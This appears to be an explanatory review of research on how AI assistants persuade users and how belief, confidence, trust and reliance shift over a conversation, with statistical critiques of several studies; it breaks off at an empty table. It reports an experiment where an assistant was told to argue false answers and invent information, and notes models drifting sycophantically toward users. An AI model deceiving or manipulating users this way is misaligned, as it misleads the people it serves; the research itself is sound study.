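# How AI assistants persuade users, and how users' confidence changes during a conversation

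## What it means for a user's confidence to change

An AI assistant that argues for a position can change what a user believes, how sure the user feels, and how readily the user follows its advice afterwards. Researchers often call any of these a change in "confidence", which makes their findings hard to compare.

In an old physics puzzle, a small boat carrying a heavy stone floats in a swimming pool. Someone drops the stone overboard and it sinks. Does the water level in the pool rise or fall? A user, Ruth, thinks it rises because the stone is now in the water. The assistant argues that it falls, because a 10-kilogram stone in the boat pushes aside 10 litres of water, enough to match its weight, while on the bottom it pushes aside only its own volume, about 4 litres. Ruth objects that the boat must float higher without the stone. The assistant agrees, and adds that the boat floats higher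 because it now pushes aside 10 litres less water. Ruth says she supposes so and changes her answer to "falls". A round is one message from the assistant and one reply from the user, so this conversation had two rounds.

### Five quantities

Confidence in an argument is how likely the user thinks the argument is to be true. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, had people rate it on a five-point scale from very low (0.1) to very high (0.9), and Ruth might give the argument about litres 0.5. Her belief is how far she agrees with the claim that the level falls. Researchers usually ask for it on a scale from 0 to 100, and hers might go from 30 to 60. Confidence in her own answer is how sure she is of the answer she currently holds, where 0 means a pure guess. She might have given "rises" 40 out of 100 and now give "falls" 20. Trust is her stated view of the assistant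 as a source, such as how reliable she rates it. Reliance is what she does with the advice, which here means whether she adopts the assistant's answer.

Ruth's belief rose by 30 points, but her confidence in her own answer fell by 20, because she changed sides and ended less sure than she began. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence on a signed scale from −100 (certain of the opposite answer) to +100 (certain of the assistant's answer), and halves the change to make it comparable with other studies. Ruth goes from −40 to +20, a change of 60, which would be reported as 30. This matches the change in her belief, as it should for someone who answers both questions consistently. A reported 30-point rise in confidence can therefore describe someone who feels less certain than before.

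Now let two other users, Owen and Ines, start from Ruth's ratings and read the same messages. All the numbers are invented.

| | Confidence in the argument (0.1–0.9) | Belief that the level falls (0–100) | Answer, and confidence in it (0–100) | Trust in the assistant (1–7) | Adopts the assistant's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, before | – | 30 | rises, 40 | 4 | – |
| Ruth, after | 0.5 | 60 | falls, 20 | 4 | yes |
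| Owen, after | 0.7 | 75 | falls, 50 | 2 | yes |
| Ines, after | 0.9 | 35 | rises, 30 | 6 | no |

Owen now thinks the assistant is unreliable, perhaps because it got an unrelated date wrong a minute after answering. He still adopts its answer because he can work out the litres himself. Ines likes the assistant and accepts everything it told her about displacement, but she never connects this with the water level in the pool.

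A perfectly logical user could not end up where Ines does. Tang and colleagues define an argument as a set of premises that entails a claim, and the probability of the argument as the probability that its premises are true. If the premises entail the claim, the claim must be at least as probable as they are:

P(claim) ≥ P(premises).

Ines's confidence in the argument is 0.9, so her confidence in the claim should be at least 0.9. But people sometimes miss entailments. If Ines missed this one, a researcher who recorded only her confidence in the argument would wrongly infer that she had come to believe the claim. Confidence in the argument sets only a lower bound on confidence in the claim, so Owen could reject the argument entirely and still believe the claim because he once tested it in a bathtub.

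There is decent evidence that Owen's combination of low trust and high reliance is common. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. They point out that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, and that someone else may trust a system highly merely because it agrees with them. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study of students, participants credited human teaching staff with more authority than AI but turned to AI more, apparently because asking it was socially easier.

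*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' scores on a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation. The questionnaire therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The two measures are related, but far too weakly for either to substitute for the other.

Jones and colleagues studied people in a position close to Owen's. One group of participants had four conversations with an assistant that argued for the wrong answer each time, and after each conversation they learned that it had been wrong. In the fifth conversation, 61% of them still ended up with its answer. Yet when later asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7. This rating is an imperfect measure of their trust during the fifth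 conversation, because they gave it after learning that conversation's result too, and because it asked them to predict their own reliance, which is not quite trust. The researchers had also picked a question on which each participant felt unsure, and unsure people change their answers easily. To allow for that, they set a baseline of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the participant's initial confidence as a fraction. For Ruth, with *c* = 0.4, the baseline is 0.3, meaning that three in ten people like her would switch by chance. The baseline averaged 40% across the study's final questions, well below the 61% who ended up with the assistant's answer.

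Reliance can also be good or bad. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as Ines does. We cannot tell from one puzzle whether Ruth has this ability, because we would also need to see how she responds to incorrect advice. Counting how often users agree with the assistant at the end does not measure it either, because a user who answered "falls" from the start would count as a success without having relied on the assistant. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, similarly advises researchers to measure trust and reliance separately, because a high or low trust score does not by itself establish good judgement.

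### Persuasion and manipulation

Social psychologists usually count any short-term change in attitude between a before and an after rating as persuasion. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, prefer the broader definition common among communication scholars, who treat persuasion as a process over time that includes behaviour, lasting changes in belief and new habits of looking for information. The assistant persuaded Ruth in the narrow sense when she moved from 30 to 60, but in the broader sense it would matter whether she still answers "falls" next month.

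Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving reasons they can inspect. Ruth can inspect the argument about the litres by redoing the division. If the assistant had cited a made-up experiment at a naval laboratory, it would have deceived her. If it had said that clever people see the answer at once, it would have appealed to her vanity and given her no reason. Her confidence might have moved to exactly 60 in each case.

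The truth of an assistant's conclusion is not enough to show whether it persuaded the user fairly. An assistant can use an invented experiment to argue for something true, or repeat a textbook's mistake while showing every step of its reasoning. Other cases are harder to classify, such as a string of true statements chosen to mislead, or more evidence than anyone could check in the time available. Users are poorly placed to make these distinctions themselves. Jones and colleagues told their assistant to argue for assigned answers, some of them false, and allowed it to invent information. When asked afterwards whether the assistant's errors were accidents or the result of an instruction to mislead, participants gave the two explanations nearly the same ratings. How much the difference matters morally is a separate question from how to detect it.

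### From messages to conversations

According to Jones and colleagues, participants in the first experiments on persuasion by language models read a paragraph that a model had written and could not reply to it. Researchers later let participants converse with the model. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research that followed in politics, marketing, public health, online shopping and charitable giving. It traces that research to software's new ability to produce personalised, interactive persuasive text automatically and on a very large scale.

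This changed what an experiment tests, because participants no longer all read the same words, as they would if given a set paragraph. Ruth's objection about the boat determined what the assistant wrote next, and a user with a different objection would have had a different conversation. Older interactive formats varied less. Wardle and colleagues give the example of an educational game about fake news, in which a fixed decision tree limits the responses a player can get. They contrast it with the 2024 "DebunkBot" study, in which an assistant tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. A single paragraph of instructions, filled in with each participant's theory and how strongly they believed it, produced about 1.4 million words of conversation.

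### The before-and-after experiment

Most of the recent experiments share the design used in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Each participant first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation, in some cases with an AI system instructed to persuade by supplying information. After the conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, the participant rated the same proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic between the two ratings.

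Researchers use the control group because ratings drift even without any argument, as people have second thoughts or place a slider carelessly. Suppose that both groups start at an average of 40, and that the persuasion group ends at 52 and the control group at 43. The persuasion group rose by 12 percentage points, but the control group rose by 3, so the effect of the argument is 9 points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so researchers can attribute the remaining difference to what the participants talked about.

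Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, use a variant in which the assistant always argues against the participant's initial leaning. They score each conversation as

(*b*_post − *b*_pre) × *s*,

where *b*_pre and *b*_post are the two ratings. The sign *s* is +1 for participants who start at 50 or below, whom the assistant urges upwards, and −1 for everyone else. A positive score always means movement in the assistant's direction. The rule makes a control group indispensable, because extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time someone gives them, and here any drift towards the middle would look like persuasion. Moore and colleagues' control participants might rate the claim that social media make people stupid, and spend the conversation discussing whether dogs are better than cats.

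Careful teams also preregister their studies. They publicly file their hypotheses and planned analyses before they analyse any data, so that they cannot later pick whichever comparison came out well. Jones and colleagues did so for all four of their experiments. Wardle and colleagues want preregistration to also cover the exact wording of the assistant's instructions and the plan for analysing transcripts. They argue that small changes in wording can produce a quite different persuader, and that if the instructions are the treatment, leaving them out of the preregistration leaves the treatment unspecified.

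### What two ratings leave out

Wardle and colleagues argue that a randomised trial cannot control its central variable here, because nobody scripts the conversations. This seems a little too strong, since a trial can still establish that a given model under given instructions had an average effect on people, however varied the conversations were. It would need further experimental conditions to identify which element was responsible.

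An average may also hide people who moved the other way. If half the participants gain 20 points and half lose 10, the average is a gain of 5. When Wardle and colleagues read the DebunkBot transcripts, they found participants who dismissed the assistant as gullible or naive, and some who grew angry with it. They suspect that such encounters may harden a belief, but this remains a conjecture. They also note that researchers have paid little attention to long-term effects.

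People may also adjust a slider to please the researcher. Giving the control group a neutral chat does not fully remove this problem, because that group has not just heard an argument they might feel expected to accept. Hackenburg and colleagues partly addressed this concern with a further experiment that counted real donations to charity. Records of everyday conversations avoid the laboratory, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they document what users write next and leave private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

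Most of these experiments also have participants use an assistant they have never used before and will not use again, whereas people outside the laboratory return to the same one for months. Jones and colleagues point out that the experiments could therefore underestimate how persuasive assistants are in daily life, if people come to trust a familiar assistant more, or overestimate it, if people learn where the assistant goes wrong.

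Finally, two ratings don't show what happened between them. Ruth's ratings of 30 and 60 are equally consistent with a steady climb and with a jump to 85 when she first read about the litres, followed by a fall as she thought about the boat. Each path would suggest a very different explanation for her change. Moore and colleagues therefore asked participants the same 0-to-100 question after every message from the assistant, though this reminded participants each time that someone was watching their opinion.

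## An experiment that measured confidence after every argument

Researchers have to interrupt a conversation to see how ratings change between the first and the last. Tang and colleagues did this more than a year before Moore and colleagues. Their assistant, Blitzcrank, argued with people about whether a fictional venue was suitable for a company event. The researchers recruited 200 people and analyzed data from 184. After each argument, participants rated their confidence in it.

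The researchers wanted these data to test an algorithm that estimates what a user believes. Two of them had worked on an earlier model that did not allow for partial belief in an argument. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes that model, in which a user asks questions and raises objections, and an explainer answers until the user has none left. The model then adds premises from the explainer's arguments to the user's beliefs and removes some earlier beliefs where they conflict. The paper proves that after every finished conversation the user's beliefs entail the explainer's conclusion, but the proof assumes that the user adopts whatever premises are needed. This assumption is more plausible than it sounds, because the "beliefs" in the model are the user's picture of what the explainer knows, and people can learn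 what someone thinks without agreeing. Still, the model cannot represent a person who finds an argument only fairly plausible, a response that Blitzcrank's participants could report.

### One round with Blitzcrank

Each round began with an argument from Blitzcrank. The participant rated it from 0.1 to 0.9, chose one of three counterarguments, and ranked four views.

In an invented example of a round, Blitzcrank argues that the venue is suitable because its hall seats 300 and the company expects 250 guests. A participant, Theo, finds this fairly likely and rates it 0.7. He picks parking from the menu of objections, which also lists price and noise. He then ranks four views of the venue from closest to his own to furthest. In the next round, Blitzcrank argues that a railway station is five minutes away, and Theo rates that argument.

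The menus made these conversations much more alike than free-text conversations. With three options in each of the first three rounds, at most 27 sequences of objections lead to the fourth argument, so several participants must have followed the same one. But Theo cannot raise an objection that is missing from the menu, and he can click on an option without having read the argument. When participants type their replies, researchers have more evidence of whether they read the argument. Moore and colleagues excluded conversations in which the participant's messages averaged fewer than 10 characters or the replies took less than 5 seconds on average.

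The ranking is closer to a measure of belief than the rating is. If Theo moves "suitable" from third place to first, he has probably come to favor it. But four views can be put in only 24 orders, and none of them shows how strongly he prefers his first choice. The rating has finer steps, but it concerns one argument at a time.

### Seven rises

Participants in Group A ended the conversation themselves after four rounds, while Blitzcrank ended it after five for those in Group B. Tang and colleagues tested whether ratings rose from each round to the next, which made three comparisons in Group A and four in Group B. For each comparison they gave a p-value, the probability of seeing a rise at least that large if ratings had no real tendency to rise. All seven p-values were below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers concluded that people's confidence in the assistant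 grows as its arguments improve.

Running seven tests makes a false alarm more likely than running one. If nothing were changing and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

A less strict method, developed by the statistician Sture Holm, gives the same protection against false alarms. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the next smallest with 0.05/6, and so on up to 0.05, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The table shows both methods applied to the seven results.

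| Rise | Group | Reported p-value | Below Bonferroni's 0.007? | Holm's threshold | Passes Holm? | Passes Holm if doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 to 2 | B | 1.8 × 10⁻²⁰ | yes | 0.0071 | yes | yes |
| Round 1 to 2 | A | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | yes | 0.0083 | yes | yes |
| Round 2 to 3 | A | 0.000034 | yes | 0.0100 | yes | yes |
| Round 2 to 3 | B | 0.005 | yes | 0.0125 | yes | yes |
| Round 3 to 4 | B | 0.016 | no | 0.0167 | yes | no |
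| Round 3 to 4 | A | 0.02 | no | 0.0250 | yes | no |
| Round 4 to 5 | B | 0.043 | no | 0.0500 | yes | no |

Only the rises up to round three remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. All seven rises remain significant with Holm's method, though the p-value for Group B's rise from round three to round four is below the significance threshold by less than 0.001.

The last column allows for the possibility that the reported p-values are one-sided. Tang and colleagues tested the hypothesis that confidence increases, and a one-sided test would count only rises as evidence. Its p-value would be half that of a two-sided test, which also counts falls. The paper does not name the test, so the reported values may already be two-sided. If they are one-sided, and we double them because a persuader can also lower confidence, only the rises up to round three remain significant under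 Holm's method too.

So there is good evidence that ratings rose over the first three rounds, but weak evidence that they kept rising. All seven changes were in the same direction, and the pattern appeared in both groups, which supports the researchers' case. But correcting for seven tests only addresses whether the rises could be due to chance, not how large they were or what caused them.

### How large the rises were

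Tang and colleagues report neither the average ratings nor the number of people in each group. This omission matters because a p-value depends on how large the average change was, how much people's changes varied, and how many people there were.

The p-value alone doesn't show how much people's confidence rose. Suppose each group had 92 people, half of the 184, and the researchers used a one-sided paired t-test, which compares each person's rating with the same person's next rating. If half the group raised their rating by one step of the scale, such as from 0.5 to 0.7, and the rest didn't change theirs, the average rise would be 0.1 and the p-value would be about 10⁻¹⁵, close to the first result for Group A. If the same half raised their rating by two steps, the average rise would be 0.2, but the p-value would be the same because the variation between people would double too.

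The later rises could be tiny. For example, if 22 of the 92 people went up one step, 12 went down one step and 58 didn't change, the average rating would rise by 0.02, a tenth of a step. The p-value would be about 0.043, the same as for Group B's last rise. A larger rise with more variation could produce the same p-value.

If the researchers used the same test throughout, the p-values can be compared within each group, because everyone in it went through the same number of rounds. A larger p-value then means a smaller rise relative to the variation between people. By that measure, the rises shrank from each round to the next in both groups. Part of the reason may be the top of the scale, since someone who has already given 0.9 can't go higher. People may also have given a cautious first rating because the assistant and the venue were unfamiliar, and then become more comfortable. That would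 produce a big first rise whatever the second argument was.

### Better arguments or a more trusted assistant

Participants rated the arguments, so concluding that their confidence *in the assistant* grew requires a further inference. In the swimming-pool example, Owen accepted the assistant's argument but trusted the assistant less.

A simple sum makes the difficulty clearer. Let *r*₁ be the rating of the first argument and *r*₂ the rating of the second. Suppose each rating has two parts, *q* for how believable the argument would be if it came from nobody in particular, and *t* for what the participant's opinion of Blitzcrank adds or takes away. Then

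*r*₂ − *r*₁ = (*q*₂ − *q*₁) + (*t*₂ − *t*₁).

If Theo gives the argument about seating 0.5 and the argument about the railway station 0.7, the difference of 0.2 could lie entirely in the first bracket, because he finds it easier to believe in a station than in a seating plan. It could also lie entirely in the second, because Blitzcrank's performance so far has impressed him. The study recorded only the ratings on the left-hand side, so its data can't separate these two explanations.

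The researchers' wording points towards the first bracket. If the arguments improved, we would expect higher ratings even from people whose opinion of Blitzcrank never changed. There is also no separate evidence that the arguments did improve. To establish that, someone would have to judge the arguments' quality without using the participants' ratings. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because the only evidence that the arguments got better is the rise in ratings it is meant to explain.

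Researchers could separate the two brackets by showing each argument, along with the objection it answers, to new participants who have never talked to Blitzcrank. Their ratings would estimate *q*, and any extra rise among people in the conversation would have to come from something else. Another method is to shuffle the arguments, so that each one comes early for some people and late for others, because an argument's content can't explain why it earns higher ratings when it comes late. This is harder to do in a debate, where a reply about the railway station makes little sense before anyone has mentioned parking. Researchers could also measure trust directly by adding one question after each round about how reliable participants find the assistant.

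A suitable control group for this experiment would have to rate the same arguments in the same order without the conversation, perhaps from a printed list. If that group's ratings climbed just as steeply, the conversation would have added nothing to the increase. A control group like the one Moore and colleagues used would not be enough, because it could show how far ratings of a single claim drift, but Blitzcrank's participants rated something new every time.

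### Whether people came to believe the conclusion

Tang and colleagues describe their algorithm as one that captures "evolving human beliefs", and it is tempting to read the rising ratings as a record of people coming round to Blitzcrank's view of the venue. They are not quite that either, because the rating of an argument puts only a lower bound on belief in its claim. When several arguments entail the same claim, the strongest of them sets the bound:

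P(claim) ≥ the highest P(premises) among the arguments.

Suppose Theo rates four such arguments 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, and does not change his mind about any of them. His confidence in the claim should be at least 0.7 throughout, even though his ratings fell and then partly recovered, so falling ratings don't necessarily mean that his confidence fell. Rising ratings raise the lower bound on his confidence, but it may have been above that bound from the start.

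Many replies in a debate do not directly support the main claim. The argument about the railway station supports the claim that guests can reach the venue without a car. Theo can be almost certain of that and still think the venue is too expensive. If his ratings rise because Blitzcrank moves from debatable claims about the venue's suitability to facts about trains that are easy to believe, he may be no closer to booking it. The rankings would be a better guide to whether his view of the venue had changed.

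Another question is whether people should have become more confident. In the position paper *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, which shares two authors with the Blitzcrank study, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) call for tests of whether people and AI systems together make fewer errors than either alone, and of how easily people find and correct mistakes. They want assistants to convey how strong an argument is, including whether it rests on good evidence or speculation, without causing over-reliance or needless scepticism.

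Rising ratings alone cannot show that an assistant meets this standard, because ratings would also rise if participants were becoming more credulous. A small design change that could help is to have Blitzcrank give some participants a deliberately bad argument in round three and the others a good one. If participants were judging the arguments on their merits, they would rate the bad one lower. Nearly equal ratings would suggest that they had stopped checking.

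### Comparing the two groups

Group B went one round further than Group A, but the study cannot show what effect the extra round had, because Tang and colleagues did not assign people to the groups at random. People who choose to stop may differ from people who carry on, for instance in how interested they are or how quickly they make up their minds. The missing averages also make the groups harder to compare, because Group B's much smaller first p-value could be due to a larger rise, less variation or just more people.

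The results also don't show what happens in longer or shorter conversations, because every conversation in the analysis lasted four or five rounds. In Group B, the assistant ended the conversation, so we don't know whether those participants' ratings had levelled off or would have fallen in a sixth round.

### A satisfaction score of 3.12

Tang and colleagues also claim that participants were highly satisfied, but the average score was 3.12 out of 5. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, as such scales usually do, that is barely above the neutral midpoint of 3.

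The 2023 study by Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues offers a rough benchmark because it had a comparison group. Its participants had to find out why a household robot called Roomie had lost its internet connection. Of the 97 who finished, 49 received a single explanation and 48 could ask up to four prepared questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction was 2.94 after the single explanation and 3.57 after the dialogue, a statistically significant difference. Blitzcrank's 3.12 is closer to the single-explanation average. It is also very close to the 3.09 average among the 11 people in the dialogue group who stopped after one question. The 37 who asked more averaged 3.74.

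Arguing about a venue may be less satisfying than getting a robot to work, so the difference in scores doesn't show that people liked Blitzcrank less than they liked Roomie. But people in a similar experiment did give clearly higher scores, so the scale could register higher scores than Blitzcrank received.

The Roomie study also measured understanding, which the Blitzcrank ratings do not. Participants answered four multiple-choice questions, and the dialogue group averaged 2.60 correct, against 0.30 for the group given a single explanation. The second figure is suspiciously low, since guessing at random among four options would average 1. Those participants must have been drawn to particular wrong answers, perhaps because the single explanation left out facts that the questions asked about. If so, much of the gap between the groups reflects how much information each received, and being able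 to argue back probably helped less than it appears to have.

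## How belief moves from one message to the next

Blitzcrank's participants rated a new argument each time, so their ratings cannot show how belief in a single claim changes. Moore and colleagues had each participant rate the same claim from 0 to 100 after each of four messages from GPT-5, which were at most 300 characters long. With the ratings before and after the conversation, this gives six ratings per person.

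### Two groups of trajectories

The researchers looked for common patterns in 84 of these conversations, all about the claim that social media are making people stupid. They worked out how far each person's belief had moved in GPT-5's direction after each message.

They then sorted the trajectories with an algorithm called k-means. It starts with two provisional average trajectories and assigns each person to the nearer one. It recalculates both averages from the people assigned to them, and repeats this until nobody switches group. The nearer average is the one with the smaller sum of squared differences,

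*d*² = (*x*₁ − *m*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *m*₂)² + …,

where the *x*s are the points on the person's trajectory and the *m*s are the matching points on the average. Moore and colleagues first rescaled each point to have the same spread across people, so that no single message would dominate the sum.

The 44 people in one group barely changed their beliefs, with a mean shift of 0.039 by the end. The 40 in the other group changed theirs a lot early in the conversation, then moved partly back and settled, with a mean final shift of 0.437. Ruth's belief in the swimming-pool example could have followed this second path, and her two ratings would not have shown it.

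The shifts appear to be ordinary ratings divided by 100, which would make them about 4 and 44 points. Moore and colleagues call their trajectories "normalized" without giving a formula, so they could also mean that they divided each person's shift by the largest shift possible for that person. In that case, 0.437 would mean 35 points for someone who started at 80. The first reading fits better because they describe the figure simply as the final change in belief and elsewhere in the paper put starting beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1.

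On that reading, the average shift across all 84 people was about 23 points, far from either group's average. But k-means always returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, whether or not the people fall into groups. If people's final shifts were spread evenly between −16 and 64 points, cutting that range in half would give two groups with averages of 4 and 44, almost exactly what Moore and colleagues found. The two averages therefore can't establish that there are two kinds of people. The researchers say that the groups mostly reflect how far people moved overall, and that distinguishing finer differences in timing will take more data.

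People who agreed more with the claim at the start were more likely to end up in the high-shift group, with each standard deviation of extra agreement multiplying the odds by about 2.8. This may have little to do with temperament, because people who started high had more room to move. Of the 84 people, 54 started at 65 or above, so GPT-5 argued against the claim and their ratings could fall by at least 65 points. Someone who started at 50 could move at most 50 points in either direction. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle without any persuasion, and Moore and colleagues' control group of nine people was too small to show reliably by how much. But the drift would have to be very large to produce an average shift of 44 points, so most of that movement probably came from the conversation.

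The partial retreat is harder to interpret. People may have thought of objections after considering the first message. But some of the retreat would appear even if nobody had reconsidered, because the researchers used the same ratings to group people and to describe how their beliefs changed. Someone who accidentally drags the slider too far after the first message is more likely to be placed in the high-shift group, and their next rating will probably be lower.

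In other experiments, many people also did not change their views, although these experiments compared only the start and end of a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to users' bodily signals, attitudes moved towards the chatbot in 37 of 93 conversations, moved away in 12 and did not change in 44. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 16 of 27 people changed their opinion and 11 did not after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them. Of another 27 whose chatbot always took their side, 9 still changed their opinion.

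### Whether repeated rating changes belief

Moore and colleagues warn that repeatedly asking people the same question may encourage them to keep their answers stable. Someone who has just given a rating of 70 may be reluctant to give 40 a minute later, because it would look as if they had not meant the 70. That reluctance would enlarge the group that barely moved and make the other group's ratings settle after the early jump.

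The questions could also push ratings the other way, because participants might move the slider a little each time to be obliging. Even the first rating may depend on whether the researcher asks for it just before or just after participants explain their belief. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, points out that explaining a belief can make people reflect on it or notice gaps in their understanding.

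A fairly simple experiment could measure the net effect of interrupting participants for ratings. Researchers could randomly assign half the participants to rate the claim after every message and half to rate it only at the start and end, then compare the final ratings. Moore and colleagues did not make this comparison. If the two groups' final ratings matched, the interruptions probably had little effect on participants' final beliefs, though they could still have changed how those beliefs shifted during the conversation.

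Asking people afterwards how their views developed would avoid the interruptions, but it would rely on their memory. *Dyadic* (2026), which describes software for conversation experiments, instead proposes short surveys during the conversation, with ten seconds to answer by default. This keeps the interruption brief but gives people little time to consider what they actually think.

### When both sides move

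Researchers can also infer people's positions from what they write, without interrupting the conversation. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this for both the participants and the assistant in *Beyond One-Way Influence*. They recruited 266 American adults and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to put GPS trackers on their children. Two groups debated for at least ten minutes and five messages with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to take the opposite side. In one of these groups, the model also had personal details about the participant. A control group read a single opposing statement and could search the web.

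A second model, GPT-4.1, then compared each message with the same speaker's previous one and classified the speaker's agreement with the proposal as higher, lower, or unchanged. The written opinions that participants gave before and after the debate also counted as messages. The longest conversation produced 25 comparisons for the participant and 24 for the assistant.

Changes became rarer on both sides as the debates went on. In a linear fit, the share of comparisons showing a change fell by 1.6 percentage points per turn for participants and 1.1 for the assistant, a total drop of about 38 and 25 points respectively from the first turn to the last. A few changes still appeared after turn 21.

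This agrees with Moore and colleagues' finding that most movement comes early, and the method didn't require anyone to rate anything during the debate. However, the later turns come from fewer people. Everyone who debated contributed at least six comparisons, but only those who kept going contributed a 20th. If stubborn people argue for longer, the share of changes would fall even if no individual became less likely to change. Fitting the line to people who all had the same number of turns would remove this problem.

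The classifier also makes mistakes. Three of the researchers reviewed its labels for a sample of conversations and judged 90.2% of them correct, though Jiang and colleagues mention only one reviewer in another version of the paper. An error rate of nearly 10% could produce a few apparent changes in a conversation where no one's belief changed, so the occasional late shifts may not be real.

Jiang and colleagues also compared participants' positions at the start and end of each debate, on a five-point scale, and concluded that opinions barely shifted. Participants who debated with the standard assistant changed by 0.87 points on average, against 0.75 in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.484). But these figures ignore direction, so a one-point move towards the assistant counts the same as a one-point move away from it.

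Their other figures suggest that the debate did persuade people. The average distance between participant and assistant fell from 3.46 points to 1.71, a reduction of 1.75. The assistant's own position changed by 1.19 on average. Even if all of that was movement towards the participant, it leaves

1.75 − 1.19 = 0.56

for the participants to account for. They must therefore have moved towards the assistant by at least 0.56 points on average, which is equivalent to 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The control group seems to have moved hardly at all on balance, because the researchers' estimate of the reduction after allowing for that group is 1.77, slightly more than the unadjusted figure. If so, the people who only read a statement changed nearly as much as the debaters, but about as often away from the statement as towards it.

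The assistant still moved further than the participants did. In 133 of the 166 conversations across both debating groups, the two sides ended closer together without swapping positions. The assistant moved more in 89 of these, the participant in 36, and they moved equally in 8. To get the assistant's final position, the researchers gave GPT-4o the transcript and asked it for a rating. The assistant had begun close to one end of the scale, so it had little room to move except towards the participant. On average it ended nearer to neutral but stayed on its original side.

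The distance had closed by about 44% of the length of the scale, but with the standard assistant, participants perceived a change of only about 29%.

Assistants also change position when the user is simulated. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes five-turn conversations with ten models, in which another model judged the position taken in each reply. In a sample of 300 conversations, the first and last replies received the same verdict in only 31.5%. In 26.6%, the model was neutral or refused to answer at first, then agreed with the claim by the end.

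The finding that people change less as a debate goes on is harder to interpret when the assistant's position also shifts. If GPT-4o had conceded half of its case by the tenth message, the participant had less to disagree with and less reason to change their view. This explanation probably applies less to Moore and colleagues' results, because they instructed GPT-5 not to hedge or give a neutral overview.

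Belief sometimes moves most after the start of a conversation. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants shared a conversation with an AI agent that was also a target of the persuasion. In two versions of the experiment, the agent resisted the argument for two turns, and participants' acceptance of it was lower than the control group's. When the agent accepted the argument in the third turn, participants' acceptance rose notably. The timing of the rise depended on when the agent was persuaded, so participants' acceptance might well have risen earlier if the agent had accepted the argument in the first turn.

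### Finding the moment with a probe

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) used linear probes to search large collections of old, unrated dialogues for the point at which persuasion succeeded.

When a language model reads text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and estimates the probability that the text has some property, here that one speaker has persuaded the other. With *h* for the list of activations, the estimate is

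*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)).

The term *w*·*h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, *b* is a constant, and the rest of the formula converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training changes only *w* and *b*, not the language model, so a probe takes little enough computation to run after every turn of thousands of conversations.

Jaipersaud and colleagues trained their probe on activations from Llama-3.2-3b, a small model made by Meta, using roughly 100 invented dialogues in which the persuader succeeded and 100 in which it failed. They then ran the probe on two existing collections of dialogues. In the first, one person spends about 20 turns trying to persuade another to donate to charity. The second has shorter dialogues, typically 10 turns, in which language models play both parts.

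The probe's performance at each turn is the probability that, given only the conversation up to that point, it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. In the human conversations, the probe did best at turns 8, 10 and 12. In the dialogues written by models, it did poorly until the last one or two turns, and it separated successes from failures perfectly at the second-last turn.

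The peak in the middle marks where people typically say whether they will donate. They may have decided several turns earlier, but a method that uses only the text cannot detect a decision until the text reflects it. A person can also agree to give a dollar without changing their mind about the charity. The probe therefore detects when people state a decision, which is at best the latest point at which they could have changed their minds.

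The probe also makes mistakes that would mislead anyone who read its output as a record of belief. In one conversation, its estimate fell sharply, as it should have, when the person wrote that they couldn't see themselves donating, but it rose again in the last two turns, when the speakers wished each other a nice day. The collection of human conversations had few failed attempts at persuasion, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 to generate more. Some of the probe's success on this data could come from differences between human and machine writing.

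The simulated listeners usually stayed sceptical until the end and then gave in, while the people in the charity conversations tended to decide halfway through and spend the remaining turns on practicalities and goodbyes. Researchers who used only language models in place of human participants would therefore conclude that the last message is the one that persuades.

### A smooth average from sudden changes

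Tang and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings on average from each round to the next, but an average can rise steadily even if no individual's belief does. For example, if five users all start with a belief of 30, and four of them jump to 70, each after a different message, while the fifth never moves, the average rises by 8 points with each jump.

| User | Start | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 |
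|---|---|---|---|---|---|
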